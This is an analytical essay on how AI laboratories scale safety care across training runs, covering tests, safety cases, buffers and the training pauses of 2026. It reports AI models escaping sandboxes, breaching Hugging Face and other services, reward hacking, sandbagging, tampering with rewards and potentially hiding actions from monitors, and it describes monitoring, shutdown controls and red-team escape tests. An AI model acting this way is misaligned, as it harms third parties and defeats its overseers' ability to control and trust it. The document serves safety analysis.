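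OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through this system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the designers already knew about the incident. An unplanned case in September is more informative. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The system flagged the escape within 15 minutes but did not prevent it, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI can also shorten an escape with a control that stops further model output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

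### Before internal use

After training a model, a laboratory may let its own staff use it to write code, analyse data or run experiments. The laboratory can now test the finished model and study how it behaved in training, but internal use gives the model access to things that a sandbox kept from it. Anthropic worries that AI systems used extensively inside a company could manipulate how the company trains their successors, or tamper with evidence about whether those successors are safe.

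Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. Because the 30 days start with this determination rather than when staff start using the model, a slow or mistaken judgement delays the analysis. The rule also does not require Anthropic to withdraw the model while it writes the analysis. Anthropic does have a responsible scaling officer who approves relevant decisions based on its risk assessments.

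In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Because the classification was unreliable, the company had already promised the same extra review, a report on the risk of sabotage, for every future frontier model clearly more capable than the earlier Claude Opus 4.5.

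OpenAI has moved towards a formal gate. Its 2025 framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's practice in November. OpenAI divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and reviews a model's safety before moving it to the next stage. During research, when the company is least sure that a model is aligned, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, the company relies more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system.

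### Before release

The laboratory has the most evidence about a model just before release. OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model that may have reached a new capability threshold, and its internal Safety Advisory Group can then ask for deeper studies by experts. If the model has reached the High threshold, it needs adequate safeguards before deployment.

Release review can also stop a model for reasons other than its capabilities. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This fault would have mattered at any level of capability, and a threshold based only on capability might not have revealed it.

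Even the finished model may be more capable than it appears. OpenAI treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better tools and ways of prompting it. Some tests also reach the limit of what they can measure. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026 it said that its current tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. If two models exceed that limit, the test cannot show whether one can work alone for two days and the other for two months.

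OpenAI ordinarily asks for no further safeguards on a fine-tuned or distilled version of a model that fell below High, unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This avoids much repeated testing, but it leaves a gap if no one notices that a short period of further training has produced a new capability.

### Which rules apply before release

The table compares the main triggers in the three companies' plans.

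| Point in the run | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 framework with 2026 additions | Google DeepMind, as described by Shah and colleagues in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors, if a model could automate AI research | Extra safeguards if OpenAI forecasts that the model will reach Critical | Preparation of safeguards according to forecasts |
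| During training | No fixed interval between tests | Security controls at High; a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards; monitoring of tool use by stronger models | Protection of the model's weights against theft if tests show dangerous capabilities |
| Internal use | Public risk analysis within 30 days of a finding of significantly greater risk | Safeguards against misalignment at High in cybersecurity; safety review before internal use | Proposed monitoring and access limits in case the model is misaligned |
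| Release | Public risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Adequate safeguards at High | Limits on access and other safeguards if tests show dangerous capabilities |

In biology and chemistry, for example, OpenAI requires its High safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, while its rules for Critical models apply throughout development. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the models the company deploys externally but only some of its internal ones.

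Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules about training. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since rewritten, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Such commitments were once common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting both development and deployment in all three policies it compared.

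Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has built or is about to build a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Both promises depend on the company recognising such a model and knowing its competitors' progress. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider a pause but does not commit to one.

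Anthropic's reason is that a company that stops alone may let developers with weaker protections set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place commitments that a company will not honour. But giving up an unconditional rule about training has a drawback for a laboratory that cannot identify its decisive run, because the rule would have covered that run whether or not anyone recognised it.

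### What one test is worth

A simple example shows how much a test can help. Suppose that a run has a 5 per cent chance of being transformative, and that a test catches 80 per cent of transformative runs but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 such runs, 50 would be transformative. The test would flag 40 of these and miss 10, and it would also flag 95 of the 950 ordinary runs. The chances after the test are therefore

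P(transformative | flag) = 40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30 per cent

P(transformative | pass) = 10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2 per cent.

Most flagged runs are still ordinary, but a flagged run is about 26 times as likely to be transformative as one that passed. If risk also starts at 20 per cent and falls with care as in the ten-run example, a flagged run should get about 65 more staff-weeks than one that passed. A laboratory that has an average of 10 staff-weeks per run should spend 66 on each flagged run and little more than one on each run that passes.

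The test reduces the average risk on a transformative run to 4.3 per cent, from 12.1 per cent under an even split. Nearly nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the one in five transformative runs that pass the test and get only basic care.

A laboratory could use a second test either to recheck flagged runs or to check the runs that passed. Suppose the second test is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently. If the laboratory retests only the flagged runs, those that fail again have a 77 per cent chance of being transformative, and those that pass the second time still have a chance of nearly 9 per cent. This saves effort on false alarms but does not find the 10 transformative runs that the first test missed. If the laboratory instead retests the runs that passed, it misses only 2 of the 50 transformative runs, but it must run 865 extra tests rather than 135 and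 investigate about 85 more false alarms. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leading companies, keeps costs down by starting with inexpensive tests and setting early thresholds before the hazardous ones.

As with repeated audits, the two tests may share a blind spot, for example if a model recognises both and behaves well in them.

### A minimum level of care

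The calculation assigns so little care to runs that pass the test because it assumes that the laboratory knows how good the test is. Suppose the laboratory guarantees every run at least 5 staff-weeks and makes up the time by cutting the care for flagged runs from 66 staff-weeks to 42. If the test catches 80 per cent of transformative runs, the guarantee raises the average risk from 4.3 to 5.1 per cent. But if the test catches only half of them, and the amounts of care stay the same, the guarantee lowers the risk from 9.8 to 9.0 per cent. The guarantee reduces risk whenever the true catch rate is below about 65 per cent.

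The missed runs may also be more dangerous than the rest. A misaligned model is more likely to pass a test of its abilities if it deliberately performs poorly, and OpenAI's framework lists this behaviour, called sandbagging, among the capabilities that need more research. If the starting risk on a missed run were 40 per cent instead of 20, the calculation would shift staff time towards the runs that passed, and the difference between the two groups would fall from 65 to 51 staff-weeks.

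In the July breach, agents that nobody has called transformative broke into another company. That is a further reason to take care on ordinary runs, even though the formula for total risk assigns such care no value. Some protections are worth having for the harm they prevent on ordinary runs, and they also cover an unrecognised transformative run with no extra effort. For example, OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access, whatever the run is for.

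OpenAI requires monitoring of tool use for every model at or above the level of Sol. This minimum protects a broad group of runs without OpenAI having to decide which matters most, and OpenAI can still add stricter measures for a model like Astra.

### How far below the threshold to set the alarm

A laboratory also needs a safety margin, because a model can pass one test and become dangerous before the next. Older versions of the frameworks expressed this margin in effective compute, or computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test its models at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic set its interval at a fourfold increase and added a sixfold buffer between the model under test and the threshold.

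The size of the buffer can be worked out from the ways in which a warning might arrive late. Let D be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, and let k be the factor by which compute grows between tests. Let h be the extra growth in compute that would match whatever ability the test fails to bring out, and let g be the factor by which compute grows while the laboratory prepares its safeguards. A model just below the alarm at one test could reach k × h × g times that level before the safeguards are ready. To be safe, the laboratory must set the alarm no higher than

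D / (k × h × g).

If the laboratory tests at every fourfold increase in compute, with a perfect test and an immediate response, the alarm has to be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. A sixfold buffer would then leave a factor of 1.5 for everything else. If better prompting and tools can add as much ability as a doubling of compute, the laboratory needs an eightfold buffer rather than a sixfold one. Testing at every doubling would reduce that to fourfold. The laboratory can also remove g by pausing the run as soon as the alarm sounds, which delays the run instead of requiring a larger buffer.

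Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to run tests on schedule when they could have been improving them, so in 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. It also dropped the fixed sixfold buffer because its methods could not predict with confidence how far a model was from a threshold. Anthropic thought the danger was minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly at the time, but it noted that it might need such predictions later.

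Abilities do not always improve smoothly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its instructions. This ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute and substantially changed what models could do. The assessment concludes that a compute increase of threefold or less might change the risk, in which case testing only after each fourfold increase would be too infrequent.

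A larger margin means more false alarms, so the right size depends partly on the budget, and a laboratory that widens its margin without adding staff may make itself less safe. Suppose that by lowering the alarm threshold the laboratory catches 95 per cent of transformative runs instead of 80, but wrongly flags 30 per cent of ordinary runs instead of 10. With an average of 10 staff-weeks per run, the lower threshold raises the risk on a transformative run from 4.3 to 5.2 per cent, because the laboratory has to spread its staff time over so many flagged runs. With 20 staff-weeks per run, the lower threshold reduces the risk from 2.6 to 1.9 per cent.

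### Arguing that a run is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system or a training run is acceptably safe. It explains why it is acceptable to continue, which a score above or below a threshold doesn't do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, draw on the long use of such arguments in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training and fine-tuning as development.

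The laboratory could make its case for the planned RL run in two main ways. It could use forecasts and tests of earlier models to argue that the model will not be able to cause serious harm. Or it could accept that the model may be dangerous and argue that the sandbox will hold, that monitors will notice an escape, and that staff can stop the run in time. It would support each of these claims with evidence, such as simulated attacks on the sandbox. Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish cases based on a model's inability from cases based on testers' attempts to defeat the safeguards.

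A laboratory can match its review of a training run to the chance that the run will produce transformative AI. When that chance is small, a short argument that the model is unable to cause serious harm may be enough. The laboratory can demand a fuller case as that argument becomes less convincing. Anthropic expects its own arguments about misaligned AI to develop this way, and it allows one analysis to cover a broad category of models so that a developer doesn't have to start again for each release.

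An argument from inability depends on an accurate forecast of what the model can do. If OpenAI had argued that GPT-5 would be less capable than GPT-4.5 because it took less compute to train, the argument would have been wrong. The evidence also becomes less reliable as models grow more capable. Anthropic recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety case, developers consider whether the systems have manipulated it.

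OpenAI began to apply the idea to training in autumn 2026. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company's guidelines of 29 September cover RL training but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise a test and set levels at which this blocks further progress. It also wants them to attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints from frontier runs, and to keep records that an agent cannot alter. By November OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process. It describes them as an aspiration, and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

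A careful argument can also support going ahead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in the month OpenAI slowed work on Astra, Anthropic published a 186-page report concluding that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the report's safeguards. The two companies were judging different models, so neither conclusion shows that the other was wrong.

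### Whether there will be a warning

A test can give warning only if a transformative run shows some sign of its importance before it does harm. Shah and colleagues state this as an assumption they call approximate continuity, which holds that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Developers could then test their safeguards on each new system and discover mistaken assumptions as capabilities improve. They could also plan for the abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale, and leave the rest until later. Shah and colleagues concede that if AI went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, developers would very probably have failed to foresee some major problem.

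Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no clear warning may come. When a fire alarm rings, everyone in a building knows that it is acceptable to leave, but people who see only smoke under a door often wait to see how others react. Yudkowsky expected the signs of advanced AI to resemble the smoke. He added that even people close to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away.

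Both positions could be correct, since capabilities might rise smoothly while experts still disagree about what the rise means. One reply to Yudkowsky is that a laboratory can decide in advance which results will make it act, so it need not wait for general agreement. OpenAI's response to Astra supports this reply, because the company tightened its controls even though it had only failed to rule out the danger. But cybersecurity is a favourable case because a tester can check whether a model has broken into a system. Anthropic has struggled to say whether a model is close to automating research.

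Smooth progress in a model can also have abrupt effects. Suppose a task has 500 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete the task less than once in a hundred attempts. If its reliability rises to 99.9 per cent, it will succeed about 60 per cent of the time. A laboratory that measured only completed tasks would see a sudden jump, but would have some warning if it also measured reliability at each step. Shah and colleagues' assumption is more useful to a laboratory that tests the components of a dangerous ability as well as the ability itself.

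Continuity does not guarantee much time either. Shah and colleagues set no limit on how fast capabilities might grow in calendar time, because they think AI could greatly speed up research. Suppose a laboratory tests its models every time effective compute doubles. If doubling takes six months, staff have six months to respond to each result. If automated research cuts this to one month, they run the same number of tests but have only a month to respond to each, and a safeguard that takes a year to build will be ready twelve doublings after the test that prompted it.

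A laboratory can include its doubts about continuity in the earlier example, which assumed that the test would catch 80 per cent of transformative runs. The effective catch rate is lower if a transformative run might show no sign beforehand. Once the chance of that exceeds about 18 per cent, the rate falls below 65 per cent and guaranteeing every run 5 staff-weeks becomes worthwhile. On these invented numbers, a laboratory could think Shah and colleagues are probably right and still have good reason to protect the runs that pass the test.

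## What extra care does to the speed of iteration

A laboratory that takes more care with each training run may train fewer models in a year. The size of the drop depends mainly on whether other work has to wait for review and testing.

### Costs that delay a run and costs that do not

Care is sequential if the next stage cannot begin until the care is finished. For example, a developer may stop training until reviewers approve a checkpoint, or bar staff from using a finished model until someone has written its risk report. Other care runs in parallel with the work it protects. Testers can examine a copy of a checkpoint while training continues, and extra staff can prepare the release tests before there is a model to release. Parallel care uses money, people and computing power, but it does not delay the end of the run.

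Many reviews can partly overlap with training. Suppose that training takes 120 days and review takes 30. If the reviewers start when training ends, the model is ready on day 150. If they can do the same work on a checkpoint from day 100, they finish on day 130, and review adds a delay of 10 days instead of 30. This works only if the last 20 days of training change nothing that the reviewers would need to check again.

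Delaying a model's release need not delay the next model, because a laboratory can train one while it reviews the other. The next training run has to wait only if it needs something the review is holding up, such as chips, staff or the model itself. Access to the model matters more than it used to, because AI companies now use each new model to write code and run experiments for its successors.

A laboratory that tests a model in parallel with training may have to discard everything after the faulty checkpoint if it finds a fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a case. In February 2026, during a training run for its model Mythos Preview, the company saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the assigned task. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic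 discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behaviour, and changed the training environments (the tasks and scoring systems that a model practises on).

Continuing to train during tests, and discarding work when a test finds a fault, is often faster than stopping for every test. Suppose a run has ten checkpoints, each takes two days to test, and one in ten has a fault. Stopping for every test adds 20 days. Continuing to train and going back two days after each fault adds about 2 days on average. But restoring an old checkpoint only undoes changes to the model, not harm outside the laboratory, such as a break-in at another company. So if a laboratory doubts that its sandbox will hold, it has to stop the run.

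Parallel care also causes delay if it uses something scarce. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, uses computing power, and OpenAI says the amount varies substantially between kinds of work. A company with no spare chips would have to take that power from training. Reviewers' time can also be scarce. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, partly because a person had to judge every environment that the automated review flagged. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During that month it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments and reinstated each one only after fixing it.

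Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the same period, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. That slowed its products more than its training runs. But some researchers also moved to safeguards for a time from reinforcement learning and pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

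### Why delays add up over a series

A laboratory that knew which run would be the first to produce transformative AI could add a month of care to that run and lose only one month in total. Without that knowledge, it may have to add a month to every run. Suppose each run takes four months and has a 5 per cent chance of being transformative, so the laboratory needs twenty runs on average. Twenty runs take 80 months with no extra care, 81 months with an extra month on the transformative run, and 100 months with an extra month on every run.

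A competitor can use the time that a laboratory spends on extra care. Suppose that two laboratories each complete a run every four months, and that every run has the same small chance of being transformative. Each laboratory then has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If one adds a month to each run, it completes four runs while its rival completes five, and its chance of being first falls to 4/9, or about 44 per cent.

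Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the month achieves and on how dangerous the rival is. Let s be the careful laboratory's chance of being first, a the risk of catastrophe if it is, and b the risk if the rival is. The overall risk is

R = s·a + (1 − s)·b.

The table assumes that the extra month halves the careful laboratory's own risk from 20 to 10 per cent.

| | No extra month | Extra month on every run |
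|---|---|---|
| Careful laboratory's chance of being first | 50% | 44% |
| Overall risk if the rival's risk is 20% | 20% | 15.6% |
| Overall risk if the rival's risk is 40% | 30% | 26.7% |

If both laboratories start with the same risk, losing ground to the rival does not in itself raise the overall risk, so any reduction in the careful laboratory's risk is a gain. If the rival's risk is 40 per cent, slowing down makes it more likely that the more dangerous system comes first. The extra month then lowers the overall risk only if it brings the careful laboratory's own risk below 17.5 per cent. Cutting that risk from 20 to 18 per cent would still raise the overall risk slightly, to 30.2 per cent.

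If each further month of delay halves the careful laboratory's remaining risk again, the gains shrink. Against the 40 per cent rival, a second month lowers the overall risk from 26.7 to 26.0 per cent, and a third raises it to 26.4 per cent. Against the 20 per cent rival, the third month still helps a little and the fourth does not. A laboratory should therefore stop adding delay sooner when its rival is more dangerous. The example assumes that the rival never changes its pace or precautions, whereas in formal models of technological races, each side can respond to the other.

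The laboratory can avoid most of the delay by adding the month only to runs that a test flags. The test in the earlier example flags 13.5 per cent of all runs, so the average delay is about four days per run, and the laboratory still has about a 49 per cent chance of being first. But the test catches only 80 per cent of transformative runs. The rest don't get the extra month, so the laboratory's own risk averages 12 per cent instead of 10.

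The two policies lead to similar overall risk. If the rival's risk is 20 per cent, overall risk under the selective policy is about 16 per cent, slightly higher than with a month of extra care on every run. If the rival's risk is 40 per cent, it is just over 26 per cent, which is slightly lower. But over twenty runs, the selective policy adds less than three months, rather than twenty.

In a more detailed model, too, a short delay on every run can matter more than a long delay on one. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates for both delays from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The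 six-week delay, during which other research continues, would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. Keeping up the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

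The 14-day wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay, but it recurs, and while it lasts, the new model can't help build the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that such a wait would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement. All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on a model of a kind of progress nobody has yet observed.

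### More time for research, fewer models to learn from

Slower iteration has two opposite effects on safety. Researchers have more time before transformative AI arrives, but they see fewer new models each year.

In the example with two laboratories and a 5 per cent chance per run, the first transformative system arrives after about 40 months on average. If one laboratory adds a month to each run, the average rises to about 44 months, and if both do, to about 50. Anyone can use the extra time, including researchers outside both laboratories. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety research takes time, and that developers need enough of it at each stage to make sure the AIs they build in the next stage will be safe.

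The value of extra time depends on which models researchers can study. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

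An Anthropic experiment supports the claim that researchers can learn a lot without waiting for the next frontier model. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward, and would give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy an automated grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. The company concluded that substantial cheating in training can produce a model that will take a long series of harmful actions to complete a task.

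Whether a slower laboratory learns less overall depends on what determines the date of transformative AI. Suppose each new model a laboratory studies removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and each month of research removes 2 per cent of it. If transformative AI arrives after the laboratory has studied twelve models, however long that takes, a laboratory with five-month cycles gets twelve more months of research than one with four-month cycles, and its risk is 22 per cent lower. But if transformative AI arrives after 60 months whatever the laboratory does, perhaps because that is when enough chips become available, the slower laboratory will have studied twelve models instead of fifteen, and its risk will be 37 per cent higher. Neither figure includes the benefit of the care that caused the delay.

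A laboratory that slows down alone is closer to the second situation, because its competitors largely determine the date. If all the leading laboratories slow down together, they are closer to the first.

Fewer models can also mean larger steps between them. If a laboratory delays a training run but keeps improving its methods and installing chips, its next model will differ more from the last one, and lessons from the last one may be less useful. Critics of a general pause similarly argue that alignment researchers would be able to test their ideas only on weaker models, and that the progress accumulated during a pause could arrive suddenly when it ended.

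A delay can slow safety research less than it slows other work. When OpenAI rebuilt its research systems in August 2026, it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Anthropic exempts research on alignment, security and safety from its 14-day wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt. Some research is hard to classify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

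### Whether the lessons carry over

People who favour learning by iteration think developers can fail many times and correct each fault in the next model, because no single new model will be capable enough to take over. Gradual progress would also let each aligned model help with the next.

Some safety work has developed this way. Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to reward hacking. It then began to build tools to monitor what models learn during RL, which grew over several generations from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment, before and during training. OpenAI found behavior in a new model that it could not have discovered by studying its earlier ones. The earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met the limits of a sandbox, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside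 it.

*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* argues that developers can prepare for a system they have never built. Engineers can trust a bridge's design without building it a hundred times, and physicists knew before testing a nuclear weapon that it would not set fire to the atmosphere. The essay adds that when a model does something people want, more powerful versions usually keep doing it. One reader replied that space probes have failed despite years of work by brilliant engineers. The bridge comparison also assumes that developers have something like a blueprint, but they train an AI system without specifying how it will work inside.

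The main objection to relying on iteration is that early models may lack the flaw that makes a later one dangerous, or may not show it until they have a real chance of gaining power. Developers who have corrected many obvious kinds of misbehaviour may have learned little about subtle kinds. Iteration could even make matters worse. If a misaligned model passed on its aims to the successors it helped to train, a company could come to rely on several generations of models with the same flaw. This could be dangerous even if no single model were able to take over by itself.

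The evidence from 2026 is mixed. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and that Astra, the newer model, never did. This suggests that developers can apply what they learn from one generation of models to the next. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and its models still misbehaved afterwards, in the September escape and in the internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra.

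Extra time spent studying weak models is also worth less if the lessons may not carry over to stronger ones. This doubt applies less to computer security. Once engineers close a hole in a sandbox, it stays closed for every later model, whatever the model's aims, although a more capable model may find another.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back training in 2026, which gives some idea of how much extra care slows iteration. The table shows the main pauses and their status in early December.

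| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls | Two weeks; ended |
| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | That run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Ended on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | Security tests by teams of AI agents | 11 days; ended on 1 October |
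| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Other RL environments | Several weeks; most RL had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks; not due to end before January |

OpenAI began its first pause after the July breach, in which, Fortune reports, its models also hacked four other services that the company did not name. It immediately stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case which work could safely resume. OpenAI set a higher standard for its largest planned run. It used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run once the new safety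 and security requirements were in place, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI ended its September pause after testing its repairs. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access.

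OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met these conditions. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

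Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments until it had built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape them. It adapted the classifier so that training would not reward models for evading it. On 31 August, some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a newer version of the classifier. Anthropic gave no date for their return, so it is unclear whether the pause has fully ended.

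The November delay did not follow an incident. It will last until at least January, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic is using the time to move staff to safety work and to protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft. Dozens of engineers have already moved and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

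### What the pauses cost

Both companies describe their delays as costly, but neither gives a figure. OpenAI says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei calls Anthropic's delays costly, and argues that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At an earlier Council on Foreign Relations event, he said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and that this had "real commercial consequences". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

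Some of the pauses were probably much more disruptive than others. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the summer's events, considers Anthropic's pause in cybersecurity evaluations relatively minor and its pause in training environments plausibly much more disruptive. It also notes that neither company stopped all its work. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 during this period, probably because the model had finished training some time before and needed only clearance for release. Customers would have seen new products arriving while work on later ones slowed.

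Outsiders cannot easily measure even the length of a delay. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its November run or will see the day the run starts. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models. If so, the company would have used those weeks and chips for later stages of training anyway, and the delay would have set it back much less than six weeks.

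Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. In the prospectus it filed in October before going public, Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month. It listed this among its risks and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in the prospectus could have had legal consequences. Investors did not seem to mind. The share price rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, although some funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

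OpenAI's two pauses in RL training lasted 25 days in total, which is close to the extra month per run in the example with two laboratories. The example's 44 per cent chance of being first assumes a month's delay on every run, so these pauses alone don't show that OpenAI's chance fell that far. Much of the time went on sandboxes, network controls and monitoring that later runs can also use. If those repairs last, most of the delay won't recur. But the delays will add up as they do in the example if each new model finds new ways out and OpenAI has to stop again.

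The length of the next pause is hard to plan for, because it depends on what the company finds. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means laboratories give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period. Axios adds that nothing guarantees they will take enough time, and that how long such efforts last will depend partly on market pressure.

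## Alignment work that can be used at any time

A laboratory can do some safety work, such as OpenAI's repairs to its sandboxes, without guessing which run will need it. Anytime alignment work is safety work kept ready for a laboratory to apply quickly to whichever run turns out to matter.

### Algorithms that can stop early

The name comes from computer science, where an anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever someone stops it, and usually a better one the longer it runs. For example, a chess program can keep the best move it has found and look for a better one until its time runs out. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys such methods for problems where finding the best possible answer would take too long or cost too much.

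*Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes two types of algorithm. An interruptible algorithm can be stopped at any moment and still give a usable result. A contract algorithm must be given its deadline before it starts, and may produce nothing useful if it is stopped sooner. Magma, the hypothetical AI company in Karnofsky's scenario, has a date for transformative AI and a lead over its competitors, so it could plan its safety work like a contract algorithm. A laboratory that doesn't know which training run will produce transformative AI needs safety work that will be useful even if it is interrupted.

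A contract algorithm can be made interruptible by running it repeatedly, each time for twice as long. Suppose a safety team writes a plan in one week, then a more thorough one in two weeks, then others in four and eight. If the emergency comes just before the end of week 15, the team's best finished plan is the one that took four weeks. Had it known the date, it could have spent all 15 weeks on a single plan. With this schedule the loss approaches a factor of four but never exceeds it, and no other schedule for a single processor guarantees a smaller loss. Bernstein and colleagues prove that with m processors working in parallel the smallest possible factor is

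(m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m,

which is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten.

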